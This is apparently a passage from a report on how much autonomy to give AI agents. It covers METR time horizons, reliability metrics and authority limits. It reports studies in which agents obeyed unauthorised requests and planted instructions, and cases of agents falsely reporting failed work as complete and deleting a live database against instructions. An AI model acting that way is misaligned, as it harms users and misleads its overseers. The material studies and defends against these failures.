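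| No-crash proof for a library | Yes, if users wait for it | Yes | Yes | Only crashes and similar failures, within the stated limits |
| Consistency test of a chess engine | Yes | Yes | The rules are, but the engine supplies both scores | No |
| Second reading of a scan | Usually | Often not | Only if the reader hasn't seen the first answer | Not if both readers can miss the same disease |
| A driverless car's crash record | No | No | Partly, since companies supply the mileage | Not rare or new kinds of crash |

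Even a perfect check, such as an exact game solver, can require too much computation to be practical. A check can also easily lose its independence without anyone noticing. If the same AI writes a program and its specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the user's request, and a proof that the program meets the specification will still succeed.

When a check covers only part of a task, the rest still needs evidence about the system. Suppose an AI writes the software for a hospital's infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. A proof could show that the pump will never exceed the maximum dose someone enters. The hospital would still need trials to find out whether the software chooses the right dose below that maximum, and a pharmacist would still have to check that the maximum is right for the patient.

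## What evidence would justify giving AI agents more autonomy?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Few of its tasks have a check as thorough as a proof checker, so the case for giving it more autonomy rests largely on evidence about the agent itself. That evidence is harder to collect than it was for KataGo, which picks one legal move at a time, or the hip-fracture program, which gives each film a score. An agent may take a hundred steps to finish one job, read text that anyone could have written, and take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money abroad or deleting a database.

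### How errors compound

Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of finishing correctly is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step job correctly about 37% of the time. To complete nine in ten such jobs correctly, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

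Agents can also notice their mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. Fixing mistakes seems to be part of how agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes their progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

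An agent can't repair a mistake in an irreversible step. If 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible, the same agent's success rate falls to 83%, and about one job in ten includes a permanent mistake. The agent can repair other mistakes only if it notices them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete.

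### Half the time, or four times in five?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

The horizon shrinks quickly when the user wants more reliability. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's estimates come from a curve of the form

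S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where S is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is a rough extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, a horizon of more than two hours is clearly no evidence that an agent can do two-hour jobs that must almost never fail.

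Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length, which an average doesn't show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who uses repeated trials to identify the tasks an agent always completes can delegate those with some confidence, even though the agent's average is close to 50%.

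More recent horizons are much longer but less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change their growth rate.

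In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can grade is therefore weak evidence of how well models do on tasks that need judgement.

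*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, though some analysts have concluded from them that it does. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% risk of failure at every step of easy tasks and a 5% risk at every step of hard ones. If half of its tasks are easy, its average risk starts at about 2.6% a step. After 50 steps it has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 0.5%, even though the risk has not changed within any task.

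Comparing repeated runs of the same task gives more information. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's analysis is evidence against a risk of failure that falls steadily as an agent works, but it depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. A supervisor therefore has no good reason to relax just because an agent has worked for an hour without trouble.

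### Would the agent succeed again?

Imagine two agents that are both 90% accurate. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If a company runs each task five times, the steadier agent gets all five runs right on 90% of tasks, and the other on only 59%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by

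outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. The steadier agent would score 1 and the other about 0.64. An agent that fails every time would also score 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

An AI agent's reliability can be assessed with twelve measures in four groups. Consistency includes whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time it does a task. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how much harm the violations could do. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

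Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

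Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased their instructions. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Recent models' stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, they were no better than older models at expressing more confidence when they succeeded than when they failed. This matters for any plan in which the agent works alone until it is unsure and then asks for help, because the agent has to be less sure about the tasks it would fail.

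Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and companies have released stronger models since. Tests of newer models still find a lot of variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 50 tasks, in which scores varied on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Some scores rose and others fell, so the averages hardly moved and did not show the variation.

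*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, running each task five times. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The researchers chose tasks that current models find difficult, so these figures understate how well the models would do on routine programming.

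### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, according to the test's maker, ARC Prize. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

Both figures are correct, but each describes the model together with the software around it, which determines what tools the agent has, what it remembers and how it receives information. A company that reads about the 100% figure and then connects the model to its own tools has a third, untested setup.

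For this reason, Pan and colleagues argue that a claim that an agent is reliable needs results from the exact configuration in use. If the company changes the model, the instructions, a tool or a permission, it should record the change and retest whatever the change might affect. An agent that has earned more authority over six months may therefore have to earn some of it again after an upgrade, even if the new model is better on average.

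### Do agents obey the wrong people?

Most tests put an agent in an environment that contains only what the task needs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added up to four hazards to 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as email and payments. In one, a person with no authority over the task asks the agent to change it, for example by paying someone else. In another, a record the agent must read contains planted instructions for an unrelated action. The other two are a request that would take the agent into an app outside its task and an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

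| Model | Tasks completed, no hazards | With a request from someone without authority | With planted instructions | With all the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 93.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 90.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 85.4% | 27.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.5% | 37.7% | 62.8% | 31.3% |

The leading models resisted planted instructions fairly well but often followed ordinary requests from unauthorised people. With all the hazards present, agents that read the messages followed the unauthorised person in 46.2% of runs and the planted text in 19.5%, averaged over the 16 models. They complied about as often when the request involved money or passwords as when the change was easy to reverse. Retrying rarely solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the tasks on a single attempt without hazards, but only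 44% in the best of four attempts with them.

These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Lia and Dipta fixed the wording and position of each message in advance, so the attacks didn't adapt to an agent's responses. Position alone made a big difference. Planted instructions made the agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when the text was in an email, and 24.3% when it was in a text message. An attacker who could try both would choose whichever worked better.

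Testing against only a few attackers can also make a system look safer than it is. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied programs that control simulated robots rather than language models. They found that the attacker settings that worked best against one program often failed against another, so they tested each program against 2,328 attackers instead of the usual 30 to 200. KataGo's defences also looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against them.

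Lia and Dipta did not test people, who also fall for fraudulent messages. A company therefore can't learn from their study whether an agent would be easier to deceive than the clerk who does the job now.

### Matching authority to the job

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which an agent's authority depends on its track record and on how critical, verifiable and reversible the task is. A new agent might work under mandatory supervision with a cap on each transaction, while a proven one might work with much less interference. They warn that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks, so an employer should count only work that resembles the new job. The system can reassign a reversible task that fails, but if a critical and irreversible task starts to go wrong, the agent should stop at once or call a person.

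*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing starts and keeping the measures separate. Otherwise a company could lower its standards after seeing the scores, or let a high completion rate make up for broken rules. The paper also recommends recording how many forbidden actions the agent attempted and how many the safeguards blocked. If an agent attempted fifty forbidden payments and the bank refused them all, the absence of losses would not justify raising the agent's limit.

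| | Drafting code that others will test | Reading strangers' email and sending payments | Running an irreversible operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low until someone releases the code | High | Very high |
| Verifiability | High, if the tests are good | Moderate: staff can compare payments with orders | Often only afterwards |
| Reversibility | High before release | Low | None |
| Most useful evidence | Success on the company's own code, and faults found after acceptance | Tests by attackers who adapt, in the exact setup | Thousands of realistic rehearsals, including emergencies |
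| Limits on authority | A separate copy, with no power to change the tests or release code | Confirmed payees, a daily cap, approval for anything new | Preparation only, with separate permission for the final step |

An agent that drafts code can work on a separate copy of the project, where its mistakes do little harm. So it doesn't need a very high success rate, but the company does need good tests, which are less common than one might hope. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark, which found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

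Because the tests are imperfect, the company still needs a fairly reliable agent. If the tests accept every correct change and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent is right only 4% of the time, more than half of the accepted changes are wrong. Four of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit in less than 4% of runs, so on work that hard, passing such tests would be poor evidence that their code was correct. The agent also mustn't be able to edit the tests. Before letting the agent release code unsupervised, the company would want a record of how often accepted changes later caused problems, and a quick way to restore the previous version.

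Payments need stronger limits because strangers can choose what the agent reads. If the agent obeys one fraudulent message in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, a fraudster who sends 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. The company should therefore hire testers who adapt their attacks to the agent's responses. They should try hidden instructions as well as fake but plausible requests from colleagues and suppliers. Even if every test attack fails, a better one may exist, so the company also needs limits that hold when someone fools the agent.

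Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. Here, the payment software could refuse to pay anyone whose bank details a person has not confirmed, and cap the total at $200 a day. If someone checks the payments weekly, a fraud can cost at most $1,400 before the company discovers it. The cap would not stop the agent from revealing confidential information to a stranger, a danger Lia and Dipta left for future research. The agent should therefore also see only the records it needs.

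The software should also reject duplicate payments. When an error message left it unclear whether an action had gone through, the agents in Lia and Dipta's study responded wrongly in about half of the runs. In about two fifths of those failures, the action took effect twice.

Suppose an agent's job is to permanently erase old customer records. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The simplest safeguard is to make the operation reversible, for example by hiding the records for 30 days before erasing them. Someone can then check the result before the records are gone, so delegating the job requires far less evidence that the agent is reliable.

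When an agent can only be tested in rehearsal, showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, by the rule of three. The rehearsals must use the same setup as the real operation and vary enough to expose a shared fault that could make many copies fail together. A simulation may still leave out the condition that causes the failure. If a single failure would be intolerable, this evidence will rarely be enough to justify giving an agent sole authority.

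The agent can still do most of the work. It could prepare the list of records, a separate program could check the list against the company's rules, and a person could grant permission for that one operation. For high-stakes tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions of this kind, which expire when the task ends. But if an operator has only seconds to disconnect a failing part of a power grid, waiting for approval may be more dangerous than acting. In that case, the organisation could approve a few narrow actions in advance and rehearse them thoroughly.

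### The cost of too little autonomy

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for short, predictable tasks with low stakes, setting up and checking the delegation can take more effort than the work is worth, so they would let such tasks skip most of the procedure. They also note that people who verify long records of an agent's work slow the process down and miss errors. A person who must approve 300 harmless actions a day may approve a harmful one out of habit.

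Refusing to delegate can also leave the work to people who make more mistakes. Suppose a company handles 1,000 invoices a month, its staff make errors in 2% of them, the agent would make errors in 0.5%, and each error costs $100. Leaving the invoices to staff costs the company an extra $1,500 a month, before counting anyone's time. With the cap and the weekly checks, each successful fraud could take no more than $1,400, so the agent would still be worth using if one succeeded every month.

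Without the cap, a single fraud might empty a $500,000 account. The same saving would justify that risk only if frauds succeeded less than about once every 28 years. The company has no test that could show this, so it would do better to install the cap than to wait for a higher-scoring model.
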